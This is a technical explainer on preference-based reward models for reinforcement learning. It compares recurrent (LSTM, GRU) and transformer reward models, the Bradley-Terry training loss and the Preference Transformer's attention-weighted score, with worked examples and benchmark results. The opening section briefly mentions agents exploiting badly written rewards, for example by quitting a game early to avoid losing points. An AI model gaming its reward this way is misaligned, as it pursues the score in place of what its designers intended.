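# Recurrent and Transformer Reward Models Learned from Human Preferences over Behaviour

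## Learning a reward from compared segments, and why history can matter

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number given at each step, normally by a rule that an engineer writes. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in busy traffic, and describes cases of agents exploiting a badly written reward, such as by leaving a game early to avoid losing points. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the engineer's rule with a reward model, a neural network fitted to people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Two research groups introduced the idea independently in 2011.

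Most reward models of this kind value each step without regard to what came before it. People watching a video do consider what happened earlier, and some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that ignores history. Recurrent networks remove this restriction by carrying a summary of the past from step to step, while transformers do so by giving each step direct access to earlier ones. The direct comparisons between them come from simulated control and robotics.

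### From a comparison to a training signal

Much of the later work builds on a procedure that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and either chose the better one, called them equally good, or said they could not compare them. Pairs they could not compare were dropped. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

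Each clip shows a segment, which is a sequence of H consecutive state-action pairs. The state is a list of numbers such as positions and velocities, and the action is what the agent did in that state. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used segments of 100 steps, or three seconds of video. They did the judging themselves, following written instructions. For a robot in a maze, for instance, the judge had to mark down a segment in which the robot had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it ended up closer to the goal than the robot in the other segment. Each judgment is recorded as a preference label y, which is 1 if the judge prefers segment A, 0 if the judge prefers B, and 0.5 for a tie.

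The reward model assigns a reward to every step and combines these into one number per segment, the segment score S. In the standard model the score is simply the sum of the step rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical rule for paired comparisons, then turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_A - S_B)}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Because only the difference matters, adding a constant to every step reward changes no prediction when the segments have equal length, so the labels do not determine the reward's zero point.

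Training adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss small:

$$L = -\left[\, y \ln P + (1-y) \ln (1-P) \,\right]$$

Suppose the model gives the four steps of segment A rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the four steps of segment B rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The scores are 2.0 and 1.0, and the difference of 1 gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that a judge prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chooses A and 1.31 if the judge chooses B, with a larger correction to the network in the second case. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is P − y, which is −0.27 when the label favours A. Since the score is a plain sum, this label pushes the rewards for all four steps of A up equally and those for all four steps of B down equally, without identifying which step decided the judge's choice.

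People also make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. This lowers the predicted probability of 0.73 above to 0.71 and keeps it from exceeding 0.95 for any pair of clips.

### Two assumptions inside one sum

The plain sum of step rewards rests on two assumptions, which Kim and colleagues separate. The first is that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. A history-dependent (or "non-Markovian") reward also depends on earlier steps. The second assumption is that all steps count equally towards the segment score.

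Christiano and colleagues noted that both were simplifications. In one footnote, they suggest a recurrent network for environments where the reward depends on the whole sequence of observations. For Atari, they already gave the reward model four observations at a time. In another footnote, they point out that summing rewards without discounting assumes the judge is indifferent to when things happen within the clip.

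Either assumption can fail without the other. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced scripted teachers, programs that label pairs using the benchmark's own reward in place of a person. The "myopic" teacher gives less weight to the rewards of steps further from the end of the segment, to imitate a person who remembers the ending best. Its reward is still Markovian. With the paper's setting of 0.9 per step, the first step of a 100-step segment has about 0.00003 times the weight of the last. A harsher factor of 0.5 reverses the preference in the four-step example. The weights become 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, A's score falls to 0.56, and B wins narrowly with 0.61, although no step's reward has changed.

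Weights can also come from expert demonstrations. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) weight each step by its similarity to the nearest step in a demonstration, while keeping the underlying reward Markovian.

The LSTM baseline has the opposite combination, a history-dependent reward with equal weights. Kim and colleagues took this recurrent reward model from Early, Bewley and colleagues' *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) and retrained it on preference labels. Their own model, the Preference Transformer, allows the reward to depend on history and the weights to vary.

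| | Steps count equally | Steps carry different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian reward | Standard model | Myopic scripted teacher; weights from expert demonstrations |
| History-dependent reward | LSTM baseline | Preference Transformer |

The literature does not always distinguish the two scoring rules. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes both recurrent and transformer reward models with a single formula that weights the steps, although the LSTM baseline as Kim and colleagues define it has no such weights. The distinction matters when a transformer beats an LSTM in a benchmark, because the two models differ in their scoring rule as well as their network.

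### The Key task

Early and colleagues designed a small navigation problem in which a Markovian reward must fail. An agent moves around a unit square for 100 steps of about 0.1 each. The square has a treasure zone near the top and a key zone near the bottom. A step inside the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already visited the key zone in that episode, and 0 otherwise. The state consists only of the agent's x and y position, so it does not record whether the agent has visited the key zone.

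A Markovian reward that gives one bonus for the key zone and another for the treasure zone would rank many pairs correctly, but four segments are enough to make it fail. Each segment starts without the key and has two halves that join at the same point. The first half either passes through the key zone or goes around it, and the second half either enters the treasure zone or stays outside. A judge who knows the rule prefers the segment that visits the key zone and then the treasure zone to the other three, and rates those three equal because none of them yields any reward.

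Under a Markovian reward with equal weights, the score of a segment is the total of its first half plus the total of its second half. Write K and N for the first-half totals with and without the key, and T and O for the second-half totals inside and outside the treasure zone. Then:

- The segments K + O and N + O are tied, so K = N.
- The segments N + T and N + O are tied, so T = O.
- It follows that K + T = N + O, and the model predicts a coin flip for a pair on which the judge has a clear favourite.

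Neither different reward values nor a larger network can solve this problem. Weights that depend only on a step's position in the segment do not help either, because the score is still the sum of two separate halves. A weight computed from the whole segment, however, could make a treasure step count for more when a key visit came earlier. History would then affect the score through the weight, even though the reward itself is Markovian.

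Early and colleagues trained several networks to predict the total payoff of whole trajectories, using exact payoffs as labels instead of human judgments. On the Key task, the Markovian network had a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for three LSTM models. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the agent has the key makes the reward Markovian. Whether a reward depends on history is therefore determined by the state description as much as by the task.

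The missing information may be a fact that the judge can see but the state leaves out, like the key. Kim and colleagues give a more physical example, a simulated one-legged robot that has to perform a double backflip, where the reward depends on how many rotations it has completed. Their transformer managed this with 300 labels, but a Markovian reward did not. The missing information may also be in the judge's mind. According to the peak-end rule, people tend to rate a past experience by its most intense moment and its ending, so an early shock can affect how they judge everything after it. Early and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same in both cases, because a hidden quantity changes with each step and affects the reward but never the environment. They leave open whether an agent should cater to a judge's bias once a model has learned it.

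### Recurrence and attention

A recurrent network processes a segment one step at a time. At each step it computes a new hidden state, a vector of fixed size, from the previous hidden state and the current state-action pair, and a small output network turns the new hidden state into a reward. The two common designs, long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), use learned gates to control what the hidden state keeps, adds and drops. In the Key task, some part of the hidden state has to change when the agent enters the key zone and then hold its value until the agent reaches the treasure. The amount of computation per step stays constant however long the history grows. Training is harder, because the gradient from a late step must pass back through every update in between. *MATE* (2026), a paper on memory in reinforcement learning agents, notes that this often makes the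 gradients unstable.

A transformer keeps a representation of every step in its context window, the most recent steps it receives as input, instead of a running summary. It connects these steps by attention, in which each step forms a weighted average over other steps, with weights computed from their content. In a reward model, the average for a given step usually covers only that step and earlier ones. A treasure step can then use information directly from the key-zone step, whether it happened five steps ago or eighty. However, a key collected before the window begins is missing from the input, and a longer window requires more computation. The attention weights are distinct from the weights given to steps in the segment score, although the Preference Transformer uses attention to produce both.

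### From a learned reward to a policy

A reward model is useful only if an agent can learn from it. Researchers usually start with a large stored dataset of behaviour without rewards, and people label a small number of pairs drawn from it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) still describes this arrangement as typical. The trained reward model assigns a reward to every step in the dataset. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns without acting in the environment, then uses these rewards to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions. To assign a reward to a step, a history-dependent model also needs the steps before it. Kim and colleagues give theirs the most recent 100 steps and keep only the reward for the last one. The offline setup suits comparisons between reward models, because researchers can change the reward model while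 keeping the data, labels and learning algorithm fixed.

Most of these experiments use implicit Q-learning, introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021). An offline algorithm that searches for the best action may choose one that never appears in the dataset and whose value it badly overestimates. Implicit Q-learning avoids this by evaluating only actions in the dataset. It fits Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward after action a in state s, and V(s), which estimates the future reward after a good action in that state. To fit V, the algorithm uses an asymmetric squared error. With its parameter at 0.7, the error has weight 0.7 for actions whose Q is above V and 0.3 for those whose Q is below, so V settles above the average Q of the recorded actions. The algorithm fits Q to the reward of the step plus the discounted V of the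 next state, and this is the only place it uses the learned reward. Finally, the policy imitates the actions in the dataset, with more weight on those whose Q exceeds V.

A weak policy does not prove that the reward model is weak, because the policy may lack the history on which the reward depends. Kim and colleagues kept the policy and the value estimates Markovian in their main experiments, so only the reward depended on history. In the Key task, a Markovian policy could not tell from its position whether to head for the key or the treasure, however accurate the reward. Early and colleagues dealt with this by adding the reward model's hidden state to the agent's input.

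Four families of simulated tasks recur in the comparisons:

- AntMaze: a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a medium or large maze, and the benchmark's own reward is zero except near the goal.
- Hopper and Walker2d: a one-legged and a two-legged robot must move forward without falling or wasting energy.
- Robosuite: a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can to a bin, with data recorded from one skilled human operator or from six of mixed ability.
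- MetaWorld: a single robot arm faces 50 manipulation tasks, by the count of *Meta-World+* (2025), among them closing doors and assembling parts.

Results for the arms are success rates, and results for the maze and locomotion tasks are normalised scores, where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. The maze and locomotion tasks come from *D4RL* (2020), a collection of stored datasets that *Minari* (2026) still calls the default benchmark for offline learning. Shin, Dragan and Brown found in 2023 that agents can reach high returns on D4RL even when the rewards are wrong, which weakens it as a test of reward models. Gao and colleagues cited this finding and ran their main experiments on MetaWorld instead.

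## Recurrent reward models that carry a hidden state

In the Key task, adding one bit to the state to record whether the agent has the key turns a history-dependent reward into a Markovian one. Early and colleagues generalise this idea. They assume that adding some missing quantity to the state would make the reward Markovian, and train a recurrent network to infer this quantity from labelled behaviour.

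### The formal model

Let s_t and a_t be the state and action at step t, and let h_t be the hidden state just before that step. The return G of a trajectory, meaning its total reward over T steps, is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Here δ is the rule that updates the hidden state, R is the reward function and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The model updates the hidden state before computing the reward, so the reward for a step already reflects what happened in that step. If R does not depend on h, the formula reduces to the plain sum of Markovian rewards. Otherwise the model has to learn R, δ and h_0 together from labels that cover only whole trajectories. Early and colleagues point out that this is a case of multiple instance learning, in which each label applies to a bag of items and the model has to infer the value of each item.

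The formula excludes cases where h affects the environment. It can cover a judge's growing annoyance with a clumsy robot, but not a draining battery that slows the robot. One use that Early and colleagues suggest is learning an aerobatics display from judges' scores. The hidden state would track which manoeuvre is under way, which a judge can recognise but an engineer would struggle to define.

### The LSTM and the GRU, gate by gate

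For δ, Early and colleagues use an LSTM, a design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. It has two memory vectors. The cell c_t stores information, and the hidden state h_t is the part that the rest of the network can read. Let x_t be a vector of features that a small feed-forward network computes from the current state and action. In the version now standard, each step goes as follows:

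- The forget gate, $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_t + b_f)$, sets how much of each stored number survives.
- The input gate, $i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_t + b_i)$, sets how much new content enters.
- The candidate, $g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_t + b_g)$, is the new content.
- The cell becomes $c_{t+1} = f_t \odot c_t + i_t \odot g_t$.
- The output gate, $o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_t + b_o)$, sets how much of the cell is visible, and the new hidden state is $h_{t+1} = o_t \odot \tanh(c_{t+1})$.

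The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The model learns the matrices W and U and the vectors b during training, then uses the same values at every step of a sequence.

Because the cell changes by addition, old content can pass through many steps almost unchanged. The gradient flows back along the same path, and each step multiplies it by the forget gate's value. Over 80 steps, a gate value of 0.99 preserves about 45% of both the stored content and the gradient, while a value of 0.9 preserves about 0.02%.

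The GRU is a simpler design with a single memory vector:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_t + b_z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_t + b_r)$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_t) + b), \qquad h_{t+1} = (1 - z_t) \odot h_t + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) drops the LSTM's separate cell and output gate, and it replaces the forget and input gates with one update gate z. The reset gate r controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate state. A GRU has three blocks of weights instead of four, so it has a quarter fewer parameters than an LSTM of the same size. However, the update gate ties writing to erasing, so a GRU that takes in 30% new content must discard 30% of the old, while an LSTM can keep all of the old content and add to it.

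### The Key task with one number of memory

The exact update rule for the Key task needs a single number, which starts at 0. It becomes 1 when the agent's x position is between 0.4 and 0.6 and its y position is between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise stays the same. The treasure zone covers the same range of x, with y between 0.7 and 0.9. The reward for each step there equals the current value of the number.

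An LSTM with one cell can reproduce this rule. Suppose that the candidate is close to 1 in the key zone, and that the agent walks right into the key zone and then straight up:

| Step | Position | Forget gate | Input gate | Cell after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.2), outside both zones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.2), key zone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.4), between the zones | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
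| 7 | (0.4, 0.7), treasure zone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that skips the key reaches the same treasure position with the cell at 0 and earns nothing, so the output network needs both the position and the cell to compute the reward. In practice, the gates only come close to 0 and 1. The output network also receives tanh(1), or 0.76, instead of the cell's value of 1, but it can rescale this. A GRU can store the key pickup on the same walk with its update gate at 1 in the key zone and 0 elsewhere.

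The labels don't identify the key, so the model has to learn its relevance during training. When the model underestimates a trajectory that includes both the key and the treasure, the training update raises the predicted reward at the treasure steps. The gradient also flows back through the cell to the gates at the step where the agent entered the key zone, but it shrinks if the forget gate is low at the steps in between.

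The two networks differ more in the Charger variant, where the reward for each treasure step equals a charge level. The level starts low and grows by 0.02 for every step in a charging zone, up to 1. An LSTM cell can track this by holding its forget gate at 1 and adding 0.02 each time. A GRU with a constant update gate of 0.02 and a candidate of 1 covers 2% of the remaining distance to 1 at each step, so after 50 steps it reaches only 0.64. To track the charge correctly, its update gate has to increase as the charge rises.

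### Reading a reward at every step

The design that later became the LSTM baseline has three parts. A three-layer feature extractor turns each state-action pair into features, which the LSTM uses to update its hidden state. An output network then produces a reward for that step, and the model adds up these rewards to get its prediction for the whole trajectory.

The output network receives the features of the current step as well as the hidden state. This shortcut around the LSTM is called a skip connection. Without it, the hidden state would have to encode both the relevant history and everything about the current step that affects the reward. Early and colleagues limited the hidden state to two numbers, which would leave little room for both. In their largest version, the output network takes 66 numbers as input, of which 64 describe the current step and two summarise the past.

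They compared this with an older way of using an LSTM, which processes the whole trajectory and predicts the return from the final hidden state alone. That network never produces a step reward in training. To recover one afterwards, Early and colleagues applied the output network to the hidden state after every step, as if the trajectory had ended there, and took the difference between neighbouring predictions. (RUDDER, an LSTM method from 2019, had also spread a delayed reward over earlier steps.)

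These differences add up to the final prediction whatever the intermediate values are. For example, a network could predict 0, then 500, then −200, and finally the correct return of 30. The training loss depended only on the final prediction, and in four of the five tasks every trajectory had the same length, so training did not push the predictions for shorter stretches towards sensible values. The model can therefore predict step rewards badly even when it predicts returns well.

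### The original test

The test covered five tasks and used exact returns as labels. Four of the tasks, Key, Charger, Timer and Moving, have a treasure zone. In Timer, the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step afterwards. In Moving, the treasure zone slides left and right. Episodes in these four tasks last 100 steps, and each dataset held 5,000 trajectories of random actions, which the researchers filtered to cover a wide range of outcomes. The fifth task, Lunar Lander, has episodes of up to 500 steps, in which a spacecraft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover.

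The table gives two mean squared errors for each model, first for the return and then for the reward of single steps.

| Task | Markovian network | LSTM, final state only | LSTM, reward at every step | The same with skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 / 0.217 | 3.15 / 101.8 | 7.31 / 0.263 | 0.61 / 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.2 / 0.068 | 13.0 / 3.03 | 11.1 / 0.069 | 5.31 / 0.026 |
| Key | 7.76 / 0.011 | 0.36 / 0.010 | 0.49 / 0.002 | 0.39 / 0.001 |
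| Charger | 7.78 / 0.025 | 0.69 / 0.037 | 0.63 / 0.005 | 0.13 / 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.30 / 0.000075 | 0.42 / 0.0012 | 1.22 / 0.000093 | 0.50 / 0.000074 |

The model with the skip connection had the lowest reward error on all five tasks. The final-state model did slightly better on returns in Key and Lunar Lander, but its step rewards were far less accurate. On Timer, where true rewards lie between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of its step rewards was over 100. Without the skip connection, the LSTM recovered the step rewards of Timer and Moving no better than the Markovian network did.

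The Lunar Lander result is the least convincing of the five. The best LSTM's return error was less than a quarter of the Markovian network's, but their reward errors were practically the same. The reported figures also average only the better half of ten training runs, because many of the others got stuck at a return error of about 2.1. Early and colleagues linked this to models that predicted negative rewards in a task that has none, even though they had already adjusted the output layer to discourage such predictions. They also chose a hidden state of two numbers because they already knew that two were enough for each task.

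To imitate unreliable judges, they swapped return labels between trajectories in the four navigation tasks, varying the proportion swapped from none to half. Errors grew as more labels were swapped. On every measure except the reward error for Timer, the model with the skip connection did better than the Markovian network trained on clean labels until the noise level reached at least 0.3. That margin is wide, but a Markovian reward is bound to fail on these tasks. The experiment also does not show how the same model copes with wrong preference labels, which carry much less information than return labels.

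### From returns to preferences

People find it hard to give a clip an exact numerical rating. Early and colleagues named pairwise comparisons as a next step, and Kim and colleagues used them to train their LSTM baseline. The network still produces a reward at every step and sums these rewards, but the sum is now the segment score S. The Bradley-Terry loss on the scores of two segments replaces the squared error between a predicted and a true return. The same LSTM processes both segments, each from the same starting state, and gradients flow back through the step rewards and the hidden states as before.

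A preference label gives the model less information about the size of the gap between two segments than return labels do. For example, one segment from the Key task might have 30 rewarded steps in the treasure zone and another might have none. With return labels, the squared error keeps correcting the model until the scores are 30 and 0. With a preference label, a score difference of 5 already gives a predicted probability of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007, so this pair barely changes the model after that. The model has to learn the size of the gap from other pairs, especially those that judges find close.

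Kim and colleagues otherwise followed the original architecture, but doubled its hidden dimensions to bring it closer to the size of their own model. A hidden state of two numbers was enough for tasks whose hidden quantity the researchers had designed themselves, but nobody knows how many numbers it would take to represent a person's impression of a walking robot.

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had also trained an LSTM on human judgements, on a much larger scale, in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their agents followed spoken-style instructions in a simulated playroom. Raters watched recordings and marked moments where the agent made progress or went backwards, producing about 5.1 million marks over some 365,000 episodes. A positive mark between two time points counted as a preference for the later one. The LSTM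 scored the episode up to each point, and the team fitted these scores to the preferences with a Bradley-Terry loss.

Their step reward is the difference between neighbouring prefix scores, the same calculation that failed for Early and colleagues' final-state model. Here the prefix scores themselves were the training target, so their differences were meaningful. On recorded episodes, the rewards rose when the agent picked up a correct object and fell when it grabbed a wrong one. Agents that combined imitation with this reward succeeded in 89% of live interactions, which is 93% of the human rate. The experiment did not include a Markovian or purely attention-based reward model, so it cannot show how much the recurrence contributed. Raters also had to locate the important moments themselves, which is more demanding than choosing between two clips.

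### Giving the hidden state to the policy

The reward model's hidden state can also give a policy the history it needs to act on such a reward. Early and colleagues reset the hidden state at the start of each episode, and the LSTM then updates it at every step. The agent receives the hidden state along with the ordinary state and the predicted reward. This makes the reward Markovian from the agent's perspective, so the agent can learn with a standard algorithm.

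Early and colleagues tested whether the hidden state helps agents by training them on the true reward, with and without the true hidden state. Agents without it did poorly even though their reward was perfect. Among the learned models, the LSTM with the skip connection produced agents that came closest to those with the true reward and hidden state, and on Timer and Lunar Lander its agents outperformed them. In Lunar Lander, its agents earned around 200 points from hovering, while agents trained with the other two LSTM designs almost never earned any. They suggest that the learned hidden state was easier for an agent to use than the true one, and that some errors in the predicted reward may have helped guide learning.

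The later comparison with the Preference Transformer did not use the LSTM this way, and its main experiments kept the policy Markovian. In an additional experiment, Kim and colleagues also gave the policy the reward predicted for the previous step, and results worsened for both history-dependent models. The LSTM baseline's average fell from 24.3 to 20.0 on AntMaze and from 71.0 to 51.9 on the locomotion tasks. Kim and colleagues attributed the decline to implicit Q-learning, whose settings assume a Markovian problem. The previous reward is also a poor substitute for a hidden state. In the Key task, for example, it would be 0 all the way to the treasure, whether or not the agent had the key.

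### Whether a transformer lacks a hidden state

Early and colleagues rejected transformers as "an unnatural fit" because transformers pass information between steps but have no direct counterpart to a hidden state that moves forward in time. An LSTM has both parts of the formal model, the vector h and the update rule δ.

This describes the two networks correctly, but it is a weak reason to expect a worse reward model. Applying δ repeatedly makes h_{t+1} a function of all steps up to t. The reward depends on that function, but a network can compute it all at once from the stored steps instead of updating it at each step. The first stage of the Preference Transformer does this, producing for each step a vector that depends only on that step and earlier ones. A linear layer then computes the reward from this vector. A researcher could also give the vector to the policy, although Kim and colleagues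 did not try this.

The more recent *Robometer* (2026) is a general-purpose reward model for robots that uses attention rather than a recurrent state. It predicts task progress and success from an internal vector for each video frame. It can also take two videos in one input, so that the frames of one attend to the frames of the other before the model predicts a preference. Compared with scoring each video separately under the Bradley-Terry rule, this raised a measure of reward alignment from 0.862 to 0.948 and a rank correlation between trajectories from 0.325 to 0.655. *Robometer* also learns from progress labels, so its values for single frames do not have to come from comparisons alone.

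The objection is stronger when applied to the memory needed to run the model, because a transformer has to keep the steps in its context window, or intermediate results for them, while an LSTM can discard each step after updating its state.

### Evidence from GRUs

*Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a rare example of a GRU reward model trained on comparisons. Kim, Lee and colleagues chose a GRU to limit computation, and combined it with a graph network that represents the relations between agents. They simulated five unmanned boats defending an area against five attackers. A script marked each defending boat in an episode as good or poor, and every pairing of a good boat with a poor one became a comparison for the Bradley-Terry loss.

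Training ran 250 simulations in parallel. When one finished, the GRU's hidden state already summarised its trajectory, so only a small output network had to run to compute the reward. A transformer would have needed the entire trajectory at that point. The model predicted the script's preferences with 94.7% to 99.9% accuracy on three criteria, including staying inside a set area and not crossing another boat's path dangerously.

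The GRU gives each boat one score per episode and no rewards for single steps. The reported accuracies compare ways of labelling the boats, so they don't show whether the GRU is better or worse than an LSTM or a transformer. Almost all the evidence on recurrent reward models trained on preference labels comes from LSTMs.

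## The Preference Transformer and its attention-weighted score

Unlike the LSTM baseline, the Preference Transformer (PT) learns how much each step's reward should count towards the segment score. Its first stage, a causal transformer, turns each step and the steps before it into a vector. Its second stage, a single attention layer, turns these vectors into rewards and importance weights.

### From states and actions to one vector per step

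A segment of H steps enters PT as 2H vectors, called tokens, one for each state and one for each action. Kim and colleagues pass each state or action through a linear layer and normalise the result, which gives a vector of 256 numbers. They then add a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the step's place in the segment and is shared by that step's state and action. Attention compares the content of tokens, so without these embeddings it would have little information about their order.

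The causal transformer has the same design as GPT language models. In its attention layer, every token produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key vector of every token j, and the softmax function converts these scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\langle q_i, k_j \rangle}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\langle q_i, k_{j'} \rangle}}$$

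For example, scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The output for token i is the average of the value vectors under these weights. Most transformers divide the scores by the square root of the vectors' length before taking exponentials, to keep them from getting too large. A causal mask sets the weight of every later token to 0. Four attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and a small feed-forward network processes the combined result. The stage outputs one vector x_t per step, which depends only on steps 1 to t.

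In the Key task, the query from a treasure step can have a high attention score with the key vectors of steps in the key zone. The value vectors of those steps then contribute to x_t, so x_t will differ between an agent that has the key and one that does not.

### The layer that produces rewards and weights

Kim and colleagues call the second stage the preference attention layer. It applies three linear maps to each x_t. Two of them produce a query vector and a key vector, each with 256 numbers. The third produces the reward for step t, a single number r̂_t that takes the place of the value vector in ordinary attention. The reward map has only 256 weights, compared with about 131,000 for the other two combined, so nearly all the computation behind a reward happens in the causal transformer.

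This layer has one head and no causal mask. Row i of its attention matrix holds the weights that the query from step i gives to all H steps, including later ones. The output for row i is the average reward under those weights, and the segment score is the mean of all the outputs:

$$z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} A_{it}\, \hat r_t, \qquad S = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i$$

Reversing the order of the two sums gives the importance weights:

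$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} A_{it}$$

The importance weight of step t is therefore the average of column t of the attention matrix. Take a segment of three steps with rewards of 1, 2 and −1:

| | Weight on step 1 | Weight on step 2 | Weight on step 3 | Output z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query from step 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Query from step 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
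| Query from step 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Column average | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The last row contains the importance weights and the segment score. Multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the products gives the same score, 0.3 + 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.4, while a plain sum of the rewards gives 2. The score then enters the Bradley-Terry model as a plain sum would, and training uses the same cross-entropy loss.

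### An average instead of a sum

Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the importance weights do too. The segment score is therefore a weighted average of the rewards in the segment and lies between the lowest and the highest of them.

Kim and colleagues remark that their model becomes the standard one if the reward ignores history and every importance weight equals 1. That is true of their general formula, but the network they built cannot produce such weights for segments longer than one step. It comes closest when all the queries are zero, which gives every step a weight of 1/H and makes the score the plain sum divided by H. Multiplying the reward map's 256 weights by H cancels this division, because it multiplies every reward by H. If segment A is better than segment B by 0.01 at each of 100 steps, a plain sum gives a difference of 1 and a predicted probability of 0.73. PT with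 equal weights gives a difference of 0.01 and a probability of 0.5025, so it needs rewards 100 times as large to make the same prediction.

Averaging also means that adding a constant to the reward changes every PT score by the same amount, whatever the segments' lengths and weights, so the change cancels when two segments are compared. With a plain sum, it cancels only if the segments are equally long. Gao and colleagues, who derive their weights from expert demonstrations, also normalise them to add up to 1, to keep the size of the score consistent across segments.

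How PT's score treats duration depends on the attention weights. Suppose two 100-step segments spend 20 and 40 steps in a treasure zone, and the reward is 1 for each step in the zone and 0 elsewhere. The plain sums are 20 and 40, and with equal weights PT's scores are 0.2 and 0.4. If all the attention falls on treasure steps, both segments score 1 and the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Such weights would suit a judge who rates a clip by its best moment, but not one who counts the steps spent in the zone.

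Because the position embeddings affect the query and key vectors, the importance weights can also depend on a step's place in the segment. For example, the myopic scripted teacher's weights add up to about 10 over 100 steps, so a PT that gives the final step a weight of 0.1, and multiplies that weight by 0.9 for each step further back, would match the teacher up to a factor of 10 in the reward.

### Rewards from the past, weights from the whole segment

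The reward r̂_t is computed from x_t, so nothing after step t can affect it. The importance weight w_t depends on the whole segment, because later steps add their own queries and take up part of the attention in every row.

Suppose the example has a different third step, also worth −1, that attracts more attention and multiplies the exponentials in the third column by nine. Row 1 becomes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 before normalisation, and 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 afterwards. With the same change in the other rows, the importance weights become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the score drops from 1.4 to 0.33 even though all three rewards are the same. A judge may similarly give a robot less credit for its earlier good steps if it falls at the end of a clip.

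Despite this flexibility, an equal-weight model can fit any pattern of labels that PT can, provided that its reward may depend on history. In the original example, PT gives a score of 1 to the first step alone, 1.56 to the first two steps and 1.4 to all three. An equal-weight model could use the change in score at each step (1, 0.56 and −0.16) as that step's reward, and its running total would match PT's score after every step. The same construction works for any rule that scores a segment from its beginning. The importance weights therefore affect which solutions a network finds easily, and which step rewards it learns, more than which preferences it can express.

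The weights also change how a label affects the rewards, because in PT the gradient of the loss with respect to r̂_t is proportional to w_t. If the example segment wins a comparison that the model had given it a 0.73 chance of winning, the slopes for its three rewards are −0.08, −0.16 and −0.03, whereas an unweighted sum would give −0.27 for each, so the second step receives six times the correction of the third.

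The same label also moves the attention. The slope of the score with respect to the dot product of query i and key vector t is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \langle q_i, k_t \rangle} = \frac{1}{H}\, A_{it}\, (\hat r_t - z_i)$$

In a preferred segment, this shifts each row's attention towards steps whose reward is above the row's current average. In row 1 of the example, the average is 1.1, so attention moves to step 2 and away from the other two. In a rejected segment, attention moves towards the steps with the lowest rewards. Training on a label can therefore raise a segment's score by changing its rewards or its attention weights, and the label doesn't determine how much each contributes.

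### What the agent receives

The importance weights are not needed after training. To compute the reward for step t, Kim and colleagues give PT the most recent H state-action pairs and take the last value, r̂_t, from the preference attention layer. This computation uses the causal transformer and the 256 weights of the reward map, but not the final layer's queries and keys, which are used only to compute the importance weights.

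The agent therefore maximises a discounted sum of rewards, whereas PT fitted a weighted average to the labels. The two can rank behaviours differently. PT gives the example segment a score of 1.4. A second segment with a reward of 1 at each of its three steps would score 1, so PT predicts with a probability of 0.60 that a judge prefers the first. But the rewards sum to 2 in the first segment and 3 in the second, so an agent that collects them without discounting would favour the second.

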